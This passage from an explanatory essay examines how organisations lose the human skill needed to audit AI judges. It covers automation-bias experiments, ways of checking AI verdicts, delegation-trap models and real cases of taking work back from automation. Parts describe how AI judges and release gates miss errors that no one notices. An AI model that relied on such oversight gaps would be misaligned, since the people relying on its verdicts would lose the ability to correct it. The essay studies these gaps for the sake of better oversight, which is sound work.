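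Yet the readers sometimes overruled the software. On the 14 cancer-free cases where the AI raised a false alarm, they gave the correct all-clear more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). The AI's missed cancers seem to have misled them more than its false alarms did. That is worse for an audit than the reverse, because a false alarm at least gives the reader a specific spot to check. The study was small, though, and its readers always worked without AI first.

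An AI can still mislead auditors who form their own opinion first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, 30% of which the experimenters had secretly shifted by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed it in 36% of the altered cases. When they made their own reading first, they changed a correct verdict to match the advice in 34%. Both figures roughly halved when the radiologists also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image the AI had relied on, although they always used the heatmaps last, when they'd had the most practice.

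An audit should therefore record the auditor's first verdict before revealing the AI judge's, and count that one.

Warnings about AI may not be enough to keep people from being misled by it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six cases. Those whose chatbot gave dangerously wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose chatbot didn't. The trial included no untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the training helped. In another experiment, wrong advice did similar harm whether doctors thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the weakness may lie in how people take advice from any source.

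### Do less skilled people defer more?

In Dratsch's experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found an even sharper difference between experience levels. Nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called 63% of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without the marks. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that, in a simulation, misleading AI nearly halved early radiology trainees' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy held steady.

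This suggests that losing skill could harm an audit in two ways, by making auditors less accurate on their own and more likely to follow the AI judge. But these experiments compared beginners with experts, and none tested experts who had fallen out of practice. Such experts may keep the confidence to disagree with the AI judge after losing some of the ability to do it well. Their audits would then contain mistaken disagreements, instead of missing the AI judge's errors because the auditors followed it.

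Hiding the AI judge's verdict keeps human checkers from deferring to it directly, but it also makes each check more work, which makes shortcuts tempting. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, human checkers reviewed only the errors that AI judges had flagged, because reviewing everything else would have meant doing the original, more cumbersome task. Such a check can find false alarms but not errors the AI judges missed.

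Even a blind auditor can share the AI judge's mistakes. Both may find the same cases hard, or the auditor may have learned the standards from the AI judge's explanations. If the chatbot company trained its newer staff on two years of AI-graded answers, they might learn the standards this way, and would then agree with the AI judge about refunds even where it was wrong.

### Can an organisation check an AI judge without skilled people?

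The main reply to this is that some verdicts can be checked without human judging skill. Later events may show whether a verdict was right, or a computer may be able to check it exactly. The organisation can also plant errors or bring in a second AI.

Breast screening, for example, can be checked against later events. If a woman gets a clear result and doctors find cancer before her next screening, the screening may have missed it, and nobody has to reread her scan to count the case. In the large Swedish trial, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This check is slow, and it needs many women because only about 175 of the trial's nearly 106,000 had such a cancer. Some of these cancers will have grown after the screening, and it takes a radiologist who can read the old scan to tell them from the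 missed ones.

Somebody also has to check the outcomes. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. Researchers then compared its alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors, who saw one patient at a time, hadn't noticed these errors.

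People must also choose the right outcome. Another system in Sánchez's review selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, and it predicted them accurately. But hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated how ill Black patients were. Checking predicted costs against actual costs would not have exposed this problem. In a simulation, predicting illness instead of cost raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

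The chatbot company could use complaints as its outcome, but a customer may believe the chatbot when it wrongly refuses a refund, and so never complain.

### What can a computer check exactly?

Mathematics has the clearest alternative to relying on skilled auditors. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a person who can't follow the argument can still trust the result. Someone still has to check that the statement in the computer's formal language means what mathematicians intended, because the program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

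Some everyday decisions allow a similar check. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested AI explanations of why a system had denied a request. Because the rules were exact, a program could work out whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed. When three AI judges were asked whether the explanations were correct, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of them, but their ratings distinguished good explanations from bad only slightly better than guessing. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, two of the three did very well. Without the exact check, no one would have known which question to ask or which judges to trust with it. A person must still write the rules into the program, which is easy for a refund deadline but much harder for a rule against misleading answers.

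Planted errors can test both an AI judge and its auditors. If the company plants 100 wrong answers among those being judged and the AI judge catches 60, the judge's sensitivity to such errors is about 60%, and nobody has to grade the answers afterwards. But the company can only plant errors that somebody has thought of, and these may be easier to catch than natural ones. Planted errors also can't be used to measure specificity, which requires answers known to be sound.

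*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows how much a test with planted errors depends on which errors are chosen. The paper studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders and has a built-in AI judge. The judge had some success with faults visible in a single reply, such as one in the wrong language, but mostly missed faults that spanned several turns, such as losing track of what the customer had agreed to order. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate meant to block bad releases flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A company that had planted only wrong-language replies would have greatly overestimated how well the system worked.

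In a later set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. But its scoring categories didn't cover most of these problems, and its developers had never connected its scores to the gate. People had to read the conversations to discover this. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the flagged rate is zero, Rogan and Gladen's correction can't recover the true number of defects.

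### Can a second AI do the audit?

A second AI is the cheapest substitute for human auditors, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used AI systems to check a grammar test that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones. Human judges found 5.5% of the pairs flawed. A panel of AI checkers flagged only 1.7% and caught about one in nine of the pairs the humans had found flawed. The panel still agreed with the human verdict on about 95% of all pairs, because most pairs were fine. In this test, no AI checker was worth more than one human judge.

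Adding more AI judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human raters better than one large model did. But when *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* combined several AI judges into a jury, its rankings had practically no correlation with the specialists' (−0.067 on average). AI judges can also share a bias toward AI writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while an AI judge scored them far below GPT-5.2's.

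An organisation can use a second AI to find cases where the two AIs disagree, then send those cases to its few remaining experts. The second AI can't settle the disagreements, and it won't find errors that both AIs make. To know how far to trust it, the organisation has to test it against something else, which usually means human verdicts again.

Those verdicts don't have to be new. The chatbot company still has the 300 answers that its employees graded before the switch, when they were in practice, and it could test any new AI judge on them. The test would be fair only while customers asked the same sorts of questions and the refund policy stayed the same. If either changed, somebody would have to grade new answers.

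## Can the loss of skill feed on itself until it cannot be undone?

If the chatbot company needed new human grades, it could ask its three remaining graders to relearn the job. That would be much harder if their loss of skill fed on itself, as the fifth link in the argument claims. Almost all the evidence for this loop comes from mathematical models. They can show what would have to be true for the loop to trap people, and how people might get out, but they can't show that the loop operates in any real workplace.

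### How skill and delegation drive each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a steady stream of similar tasks, does some of them alone and gives the rest to an AI. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the situation: the person's skill (S), the AI's skill (A) and the share of tasks the person delegates (D). A skill of 1 means perfect work. Skill changes over time like this:

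change in S = S(1 − S) × [(1 − D)(1 − S) − ΔDS]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster when they have more left to learn. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks they delegate and with how much skill they have. The decay strength, Δ, sets how strong forgetting is relative to learning. The factor S(1 − S) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end.

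If a manager fixes D permanently, learning and forgetting balance at a single level of skill:

S = (1 − D) / (1 − D + ΔD)

People end up at this level wherever they started, unless they started at exactly 0 or 1. If the manager later sets D back to zero, their skill climbs back towards perfect, so the loss caused by less practice can be undone.

The trap appears when people choose for themselves how much to delegate:

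change in D = κD(1 − D) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

Here (1 − S)² measures how bad the person's own work is on average, and (1 − A)² measures the same for the AI. People delegate more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

Now there are two stable end states. In one, the person has perfect skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the person has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a saddle point, a balance as precarious as a ball resting on a ridge. There the person is exactly as skilled as the AI, so has no reason to change how much they delegate, and gets just enough practice to stay at that level. This happens when

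D = (1 − A) / (1 − A + ΔA)

With a decay strength of 2, the paper's default, and an AI skill of 0.5, the formula gives a delegation threshold of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 33%. An equally skilled person who delegates 40% of their tasks gains 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from learning and loses 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40 to forgetting, so their skill falls. The AI is now better than they are, so they delegate more, and the decline continues until they depend on it completely. If they had delegated 30%, learning (0.35) would have outweighed forgetting (0.30), and they would have pulled ahead of the AI and gradually stopped using it. Two equally skilled people can therefore end up at opposite extremes because one once delegated ten percentage points more than the other, which is what the paper means by path dependence.

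With an AI skill of 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.8), or about 5%. A person as good as this AI would have to do about 95% of their tasks alone to stay that good.

People who are less skilled than the AI tip into dependence at lower levels of delegation than people who are more skilled than it. Solving the paper's equations numerically for an AI with a skill of 0.5, with the default κ of 3, puts the tipping point at about 24% delegation for someone with a skill of 0.4 and about 43% for someone with a skill of 0.6. Beginners are therefore the most vulnerable, but even an expert who delegates enough can become dependent.

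A better AI makes dependence easier to fall into but less harmful. A fully dependent person's work is as good as the AI's, so their average loss is 0.25 with an AI of skill 0.5 and 0.01 with an AI of skill 0.9. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI and uses it will sooner or later do worse than if they had practised alone. But they assume that practice eventually makes people perfect, and so better than any AI with a skill below 1. Their result therefore has little bearing on tasks where the AI is already better than people could ever become.

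AI assistance can lower long-run productivity even if the loss of skill doesn't feed on itself until it cannot be undone. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models people who move up skill levels faster when they put in more effort, but who choose to put in less when AI assists them. More assistance then lowers long-run productivity if the lost skill outweighs the immediate gain. An employer who noticed this could reduce the assistance again.

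### Is there a dangerous level of AI skill?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim that human skill collapses once AI passes a critical level, which they put at about 0.85. Using the same letters as before, their equations are:

change in S = α(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − D) − βSD

change in D = D(1 − D) × [γ(A − S) + δD]

The learning rate is α and the forgetting rate is β. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn. In the second equation, γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's skill and their own, and δ is the strength of peer pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do.

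Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. The people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. Their average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's level was below 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when the AI's level was 0.85, at 0.162 when it was 0.90 and at 0.045 when it was 0.95. When the researchers varied the rates, the steepest part of the fall stayed at AI levels between about 0.82 and 0.92.

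This threshold seems to depend heavily on the simulated people's starting skill and delegation. In the paper's supplementary calculation, a population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates only 2% keeps nearly all its skill with any AI below 1. The threshold is lower in the simulations, which the paper attributes to random variation pushing some people over the boundary into dependence. Even without this variation, the paper's two equations lead to dependence for a population that starts with a skill of 0.8 and delegates 10%, given the baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ and δ = 0.5) and an AI of 0.85. That AI is better than these people from the first step, so they begin delegating more straight away.

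The starting point also undermines the paper's warning about real AI systems. Park and colleagues divide each system's benchmark scores by those of human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and they conclude that AI reached the critical region in 2023. But on that scale an expert's skill is 1, and for people who start near 1 and delegate little, the equations give no threshold until the AI matches them. Many current systems probably do match experts on those tests, but that is a different argument from the one about 0.85.

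### How much skill does a practice share preserve?

The table shows how much skill remains at different practice shares, meaning the fraction of cases that people still judge without AI. The columns for Huang and Vishnoi come from their formula for fixed delegation, and the last column comes from Park and colleagues' simulations with an AI of 0.9. The models use different scales for skill, so the columns show how quickly skill rises with practice, but not which model predicts that more skill remains.

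| Practice share | Huang and Vishnoi, Δ = 2 | Huang and Vishnoi, Δ = 0.1 | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

A practice share of 20% keeps skill at 0.11 if the decay strength is 2, but at 0.71 if it is 0.1. So the same policy could be nearly useless or quite effective, depending on the decay strength, which nobody has measured for judging. It would be high for a skill that takes years to learn and fades within months, and low for one that people keep for years or can refresh in an afternoon.

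In Park and colleagues' 20% result, the simulated people's skill fell from about 0.8 to 0.305, a loss of roughly three-fifths. With no policy it fell to 0.159, which is why they describe the result as preserving 92% more capability. The no-policy group also got a little practice, because the AI failed at random in 5% of steps. In a separate set of simulations, average skill rose from 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI to 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. Outages help in this model because, like compulsory practice, they make people use their own skill.

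A practice share can also remove the trap altogether if it keeps people better than the AI. Suppose a company requires 20% practice and lets employees decide about the rest. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, with a decay strength of 0.1, the employees' skill can't settle below 0.71. If the AI's skill is 0.5, they will see that they outperform it and choose to delegate less. If the AI's skill is 0.9, they will delegate as much as the rule allows and stay at 0.71. With a decay strength of 2, the rule holds their skill at only 0.11, which is too low to prevent dependence on either AI.

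### Recovery with the AI switched off

Park and colleagues say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their own equation doesn't support this. With delegation at zero, forgetting disappears and only learning remains:

change in S = α(S + ε)(1 − S)

Solving this gives the time needed to climb from a skill of S₀ to a skill of S₁:

time = [ln((S₁ + ε)/(1 − S₁)) − ln((S₀ + ε)/(1 − S₀))] / [α(1 + ε)]

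Going from zero to half skill takes about 4.6/α steps, where α is the learning rate. Starting from 0.1 instead of zero takes about 2.1/α steps, so even a small remnant of skill cuts the time by more than half. At the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, these times are about 92 and 42 steps.

The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 time units for the climb from zero to half skill, but its main text gives 77.8 for recovery at the same ε. The 2,000 figure matches 1/(αε), which reflects how slowly learning begins. But learning speeds up as skill returns, because each gain makes the next one easier.

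In this model, skill takes about as long to regain as to lose. At the baseline rates, it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in about 69 steps of full delegation and returns to 0.8 in about 69 steps with the AI switched off. If that loss took a decade of delegation, repairing it would take about another decade of practice.

The paper doesn't specify how long a step is, so there is no way to tell how many years any of this would take. Its analysis of school test scores gives a learning rate of 0.013, also without a time unit. At that rate, going from zero to half skill would take about 350 years if the unit is a year and about 30 years if it is a month. A company couldn't use either figure to estimate how quickly a lapsed grader could relearn the job, because the rate comes from national averages.

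In both models, therefore, people stay trapped mainly because they keep delegating. People with no skill who still have an AI of 0.9 available will see that it does far better than they do, so in the models they go straight back to it. Someone who keeps the AI switched off for long enough recovers, though in Huang and Vishnoi's model only if they have some skill left to start from. For the chatbot company, this suggests that a take-back would fail if the graders could return to the AI judge whenever they found the work difficult, but could succeed if managers ruled that out until the graders were good enough.

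Recovery could still take very long if the last competent graders have left. Neither of these two models, nor Gan and Gan's, includes the loss of teachers, which would presumably lower the learning rate α. Recovery time is inversely proportional to α, so learning a tenth as fast would lengthen recovery from 92 steps to about 920.

### Do the models fit real data?

Neither paper provides evidence that the loop exists. Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as qualitative and use made-up data covering four periods to illustrate how to estimate its parameters. They point out that a person's skill can't be measured from the tasks they choose to do alone, since people may keep the easy ones. Measuring it would require having people do randomly chosen test tasks without AI.

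Park and colleagues say they calibrated their model in four fields, including colonoscopy and aviation. For each field, they took a single figure for the loss of skill and calculated the forgetting rate that would produce it over the relevant period. Any single figure can be matched this way, so the fit does not test the model, as they partly acknowledge. The figures are also unreliable. For aviation, they treat the share of pilots who failed a test as the amount of skill lost, although nobody had tested those pilots earlier in their careers.

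A deeper problem with these four fits is that they leave out learning, and the paper simply sets the learning rate at 1. Taken literally, that rate means a doctor with no skill would be halfway to mastery in under five weeks, because the unit of time for colonoscopy is a week. The Polish doctors also did almost half of their procedures unaided during the study. With learning included at a rate of 1, this much practice should have limited their loss to about 4%, but the paper is trying to explain a loss of 21%.

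The analysis of school test scores is more substantial. It covers 102 average maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, taken from the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds, and uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The skill equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores with three parameters, but much of that variation is probably the lasting difference between high-scoring and low-scoring countries. The equation also needs a starting score for each country, which the count of three parameters leaves out. The count for a rival model of simple exponential decline includes these 15 starting scores, so the claim that the skill equation needs far fewer parameters looks unfair.

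Internet adoption is also a crude measure of how much of their maths pupils delegate. Scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as changes in teaching or, in the last round, the pandemic. Most importantly, the analysis takes delegation from the adoption figures, so it tests only the skill equation, while the trap also depends on how delegation responds to skill. Park and colleagues call their threshold a hypothesis and concede that the evidence doesn't yet support it.

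### What changes when people copy one another?

The trap seems to arise in a narrower range of conditions in models of groups, such as organisations, where people can see how their colleagues are doing. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models people who choose between working without AI and using it, and who tend to copy whoever is doing better. It sets the value of a fully skilled person's unaided work at 1 and compares the benefit of using AI with that. It also assumes that AI-assisted work loses some value as more people use AI, because their output becomes more alike.

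When the researchers gave everyone the same average skill, the benefit of AI had to rise to about 0.92 before most people adopted it, and then fall to about 0.33 before they gave it up. Between those values, a group stayed in whichever state it was already in. When they followed each person's skill separately, the range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who still work alone keep their skill, so they remain worth copying even when the group's average has dropped. The narrower range appeared when skills changed about as fast as people switched between working alone and using AI. If people switch much more often, everyone ends up with similar skill and the wider range returns.

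Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, asks what lets a fully dependent group return to working without AI. In a simple version of the model, experts adopt AI only if its benefit exceeds 1. Once everyone is dependent, a person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, and others will copy that person only if he or she becomes good enough before going back to AI. The group returns if the benefit of AI falls below a threshold, which was 0.32 in the main example and 0.49 when people relearned twice as fast. The speed of forgetting does not affect this threshold, because everyone has already lost their skill by then, but faster forgetting makes it easier for a group to tip into dependence in the first place.

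A brief increase in the benefit of AI can cause lasting dependence on it. Lambiotte temporarily raised the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. None of 20 simulated groups stayed dependent after 15 time units at the higher level, but all of them did after 17. If people reconsidered their use of AI about once a week, 17 time units would be roughly four months. This is only an illustration because nobody has calibrated the model against data.

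Who holds the remaining skill also matters. In one of Lambiotte's examples, skill held by people still working without AI did about three times as much to help the group recover as the same amount held by AI users. A company where a few people still judge without AI may therefore be better off than one where everybody remembers a little. But this is true only if colleagues can see that those few are doing well.

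### When people delegate evaluation itself

All these models assume that people can compare their own work with the AI's. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an outside evaluator, such as a teacher or a benchmark, scores every piece of work against a fixed target. Those scores protect skilled people from relying too much on a poor AI. Someone with a skill of 0.9 who delegates half their tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 will see from the scores that the AI does worse, delegate less, and recover any skill they have lost. But if a company hands evaluation over to AI as well, these scores may no longer exist.

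Huang and Vishnoi also model people who misjudge the AI's skill. Suppose the AI's real skill is 0.5 and the person's is 0.9. With accurate scores and the default settings, the person tips into dependence only if they delegate more than about 73% of their tasks. If they believe the AI is as good as they are, that threshold drops to about 5%. The chatbot company's belief about its AI judge comes from the 300 answers it checked before the switch. If the judge has become less accurate since then, the company has no routine way to find out.

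The problem would be worse if the AI judge supplied the scores. It would normally agree with its own verdicts and count every disagreement as the person's mistake, so people would come to see it as perfect. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, everyone who delegates anything to an AI they believe is perfect eventually becomes fully dependent on it. People would also learn less well, because they would be practising to meet the AI judge's standards, including its errors.

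Without scores, the loop might never start, because people would have no evidence that the AI was doing better, and delegation would stay where managers had set it. But judgment can be handed over completely without a loop. The chatbot company went from no delegation to full delegation in one step because the AI judge was cheap and seemed accurate. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, the factor D(1 − D) is zero at full delegation, so delegation never changes again, however bad the AI is. This is partly a quirk of the mathematics, since a manager can always order a change. But it is also fairly realistic, because if nobody judges cases unaided, the company has nothing to compare the AI judge's verdicts with and no obvious reason to order one.

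The missing evaluator also affects which remedies could work. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that people cut back on delegating faster when they see evidence that the AI is doing worse than they are, but that can't help if nobody collects the evidence. They also suggest a fixed penalty for delegating, which works even without evidence about the AI's performance. In their model, a penalty of 0.15 makes an AI with a skill of 0.9 only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.6.

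## Have people taken work back from machines after losing practice?

In the models, people recover their skill if something keeps them away from the AI for long enough. A real organisation that wants to take back a category of judgment needs four things:

1. someone who notices that the machine's verdicts are wrong
2. people who can still judge
3. people who can train others
4. enough staff for the volume of work

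Well-documented attempts are rare. They probably also make take-back look easier than it is, because an organisation that never notices a fault never tries.

### How quickly do people relearn?

People usually relearn a lapsed skill faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call this effect savings and measure it as the share of the original effort that a person is spared the second time:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

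A grader who first needed 40 hours of training, and later gets back to the same accuracy in 10, has savings of 75%.

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who devised the measure in the 1880s, memorised lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them later. His savings were about 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day, 25% after six days and 21% after a month. These results come from one man, who learned meaningless material just well enough to recite it. People should retain much more of a skill they have used for years. There seems to be no comparable figure for judging skill, although the radiologists who stopped using AI were reporting more lung nodules than ever after three months.

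Savings matter because a test on the first day back doesn't show how soon people could do the job again. Suppose one of the chatbot company's former graders and one of its newer employees both grade 70% of answers correctly. The former grader might be back to 95% within a week, while the newer employee might need two months to get there. To find out, the company could have both practise on 200 of the 300 answers that its staff graded before the switch, tell them after each one whether they were right, and test them on the other 100.

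### The accountants who lost their software

The fullest account of people taking work back is about a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues gave it the pseudonym AccComp in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). The same group returned to the case with more interviews in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

AccComp did other companies' accounts, including the records of their buildings, machinery and other long-lasting assets. Accountants spread the cost of such an asset over several years, which is called depreciation. In Finland a company's accounts and its tax return can show different amounts of depreciation, so someone has to track the difference from year to year. The rules change often, and the tax office gives little practical advice on applying them.

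A specialised program did nearly all of this work. The accountants entered an asset's cost and how they planned to depreciate it, and the program produced finished tax forms. It mostly did calculations and wasn't AI. But the accountants were still legally responsible for its reports, which put them in much the same position as people auditing an AI judge.

In 2015 managers dropped the program because they wanted one accounting system for everything. According to the 2018 paper, the company had used it for over a decade, but the fuller account dates its use from 2008, or seven years. The new system had no special functions for these assets, so the accountants had to work out depreciation in spreadsheets. Several times they didn't know how to calculate or report it.

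They had also lost track of what the program did. One of its jobs was to allocate depreciation differences to assets. The people planning the new system left this out as a "luxury feature" without realising what it was, and nobody did it by hand. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. One accountant recalled that it took the team a year to notice the missing allocations.

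So the first failure at AccComp was a failure to notice, but the company also had too few people who could judge or teach. The employee responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date left soon after the decision to drop the program. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing amounts with a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. The accountants had spreadsheets too, so they seem to have lacked knowledge more than tools.

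The accountants relearned the work partly from the program. They could still open old client records in it, so they compared its figures with their own and tried to work out its rules. They also studied tax law, asked colleagues in other departments, worked through example cases together and wrote manuals. Managers sent them on outside courses and made attendance compulsory, which it hadn't been before. One accountant who had mainly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

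By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving, but the researchers give no date for a full recovery. They relied on interviews and didn't test anyone's skills, and only four interviewees had experienced the loss of skill first-hand. At least one of the accountants who struggled had never done the work by hand, so hers was partly a case of never-skilling. The researchers describe the team's recovery as a whole, so it isn't clear whether a colleague who had once known the work relearned it faster than she learned it.

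The accountants had a big advantage over people taking work back from a faulty AI judge, because their program had been right and they could safely learn from its old reports.

### Why did nobody at AccComp notice?

While the program was running, its reliability hid the loss. The tax office had no complaints, and when it asked a question, an accountant could usually copy the answer from the program's report. One accountant recalled not paying attention during internal training because the program would apply any new tax rule anyway. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think these explanations may have encouraged reliance on the program, because people felt they could always look something up later.

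Managers had no more reason to worry than the accountants did. They encouraged most of the staff to attend outside training but didn't require it, and they never assessed anyone's skill. The team leader said, "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use" (FAMSyst is the researchers' name for the program). The head of the unit, who knew the work well, discovered the loss of skill only when she asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from and was told they came from the program's report.

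The researchers describe this as two vicious circles. In one, people rely on the program, stop following what it does and lose skill, which makes the work look harder and the program more necessary. In the other, managers are content with the time saved and stop enforcing training. This is the closest thing to a real example of the self-reinforcement in the models. However, the researchers built their diagram from interviews about the past, so it is an interpretation rather than a test.

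After the switch, the accountants pleaded for automatic functions in the new system. Managers largely refused at first because they thought the accountants themselves should have the knowledge. This fits the models well, since with those functions the accountants would have had little reason to relearn anything. AccComp later tried to automate the more repetitive parts again. Its accounting manager valued the regained knowledge but said that profit margins were so thin that "automation is the way to go". An organisation that has recovered a skill may still find it too expensive to keep using.

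### YouTube brings back its moderators

In 2020, YouTube moved moderation work back from AI to people. Its software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and people judge most of them. When the pandemic began in March, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let the software remove more videos without a human check. The moderation team had 10,000 people, according to a Financial Times report reposted by Low (2020).

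Between April and June YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter, according to Tubefilter (2020). The company had expected more mistakes. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to take down more harmless videos rather than leave more harmful ones up. The company also mostly stopped giving uploaders formal penalties for videos that no person had reviewed.

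After this change, uploaders won 50% of their appeals against removals, up from 25% in the previous quarter. They appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so YouTube restored at most about 170,000 videos, though many people with a good case may never have appealed. In September, about six months after sending reviewers home, YouTube said it was bringing more of them back.

YouTube could see the software's mistakes because uploaders appealed when it wrongly removed their videos. If the software had left harmful videos up instead, their uploaders would have had no reason to appeal.

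YouTube was short of staff who could come to work. Some reviewers had worked throughout and the rest had been away for only a few months, so they had probably lost little skill. The company had also never planned to do without them. The case shows that an organisation can reverse a short handover quickly if it keeps its people, but it provides little evidence about what happens after years.

### Rebuilding a laboratory in Ireland

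Ireland sent most of its cervical smears to another country to be read, and has spent years trying to bring the work back. The readers there were people, not AI, but the task is much like what AI judges do. A reader looks through tens of thousands of cells on a slide for the few that might be abnormal.

In June 2006 Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) decided to send cervical smears abroad to be read for two years, according to The Irish Times' *HSE had ‘no interest’ in developing Irish cytology screening*. The American company Quest Diagnostics cleared a backlog of 40,000 smears within six months. It then won two more two-year contracts and a four-year one, the Irish Examiner's *Smear test screening still outsourced to US, six years on* reports. A union official warned at the time that Ireland was losing a valuable skill. Ireland kept some of that skill, because some laboratories in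 Dublin still read smears.

The work stayed abroad in those years for reasons other than lost skill. Oireachtas (2008), the record of a parliamentary debate, lists the conditions for bidding on the 2008 contract: independent accreditation, at least 25,000 smears a year and results within ten days. Public laboratories were also struggling under a hiring ban. A minimum volume can make a handover hard to reverse even if everyone keeps their skill, because a laboratory that has lost its smears no longer meets the minimum needed to bid for them.

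A scandal prompted the push to bring smear reading back to Ireland. In 2018 it emerged that some women with cervical cancer had never been told that reviewers had rechecked their old smears, often with a different result, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s cervical cancer samples still being screened abroad*. That year Ireland decided to develop a national laboratory at the Coombe, a Dublin maternity hospital that already read some smears. The government also offered every eligible woman an extra test, which brought in 100,000 more samples and further strained the laboratories, according to the National Screening Service's *Implementation of Prof MacCraith Report* (2023).

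A cyberattack stopped the Coombe hospital's cervical screening work in December 2021, and the hospital also lost essential cytopathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from cells, to retirement and long-term sickness. When an official review team visited in August 2022, the hospital was reading no smears. Nobody there met the requirements for lead pathologist, and the team was concerned about retraining screeners after a long break. The HSE's *Scoping Inquiry into the CervicalCheck Screening Programme Implementation Review Report* (2022) reports these findings. The hospital had by then engaged a specialist from London who visited once a month, but it also had unresolved problems with quality checks and missing data, so more experts alone would not have restarted screening.

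The new laboratory opened in December 2022 with a lead pathologist, Aoife Doyle, who had earned a British certificate in the subject only the year before. Doyle told Quinlan (2023), in *Building trust in cervical screening*, that the laboratory had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time screeners and would need 16 to 18 to serve most of the country. Ireland's pathology faculty had put cervical cytology back into its training curriculum. Doyle hoped the laboratory would become the country's main one within five years.

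In 2023 the work stopped again for six months, this time over accreditation. The head of the screening service said quality and safety were not in question, according to The Irish Times' *Coombe lab resumes CervicalCheck work after six-month interruption* (2023).

The table shows how much of the work Ireland has done itself. The 2021 figures come from the HSE, the 2024 figures from The Irish Times' *More than 80% of CervicalCheck samples handled by private international labs* (2025), and the 2025 figure from Murphy (2025), the screening service's chief executive.

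| Period | Samples processed in Ireland |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 40,000 of 350,000 (11%) |
| Most of 2022 | none |
| 2024 | 34,103 of 220,677 (15%) |
| October 2025 | 25% |

The Irish Times' *Inside Ireland's cervical cancer test lab* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the laboratory could test most Irish women's samples. This may be its capacity rather than the share it actually tests, because Murphy had not expected the next big increase until 2028 or 2029. The percentages also overstate how much human judging has returned, because a machine now tests every sample for the virus that causes cervical cancer, and people examine only the samples that test positive.

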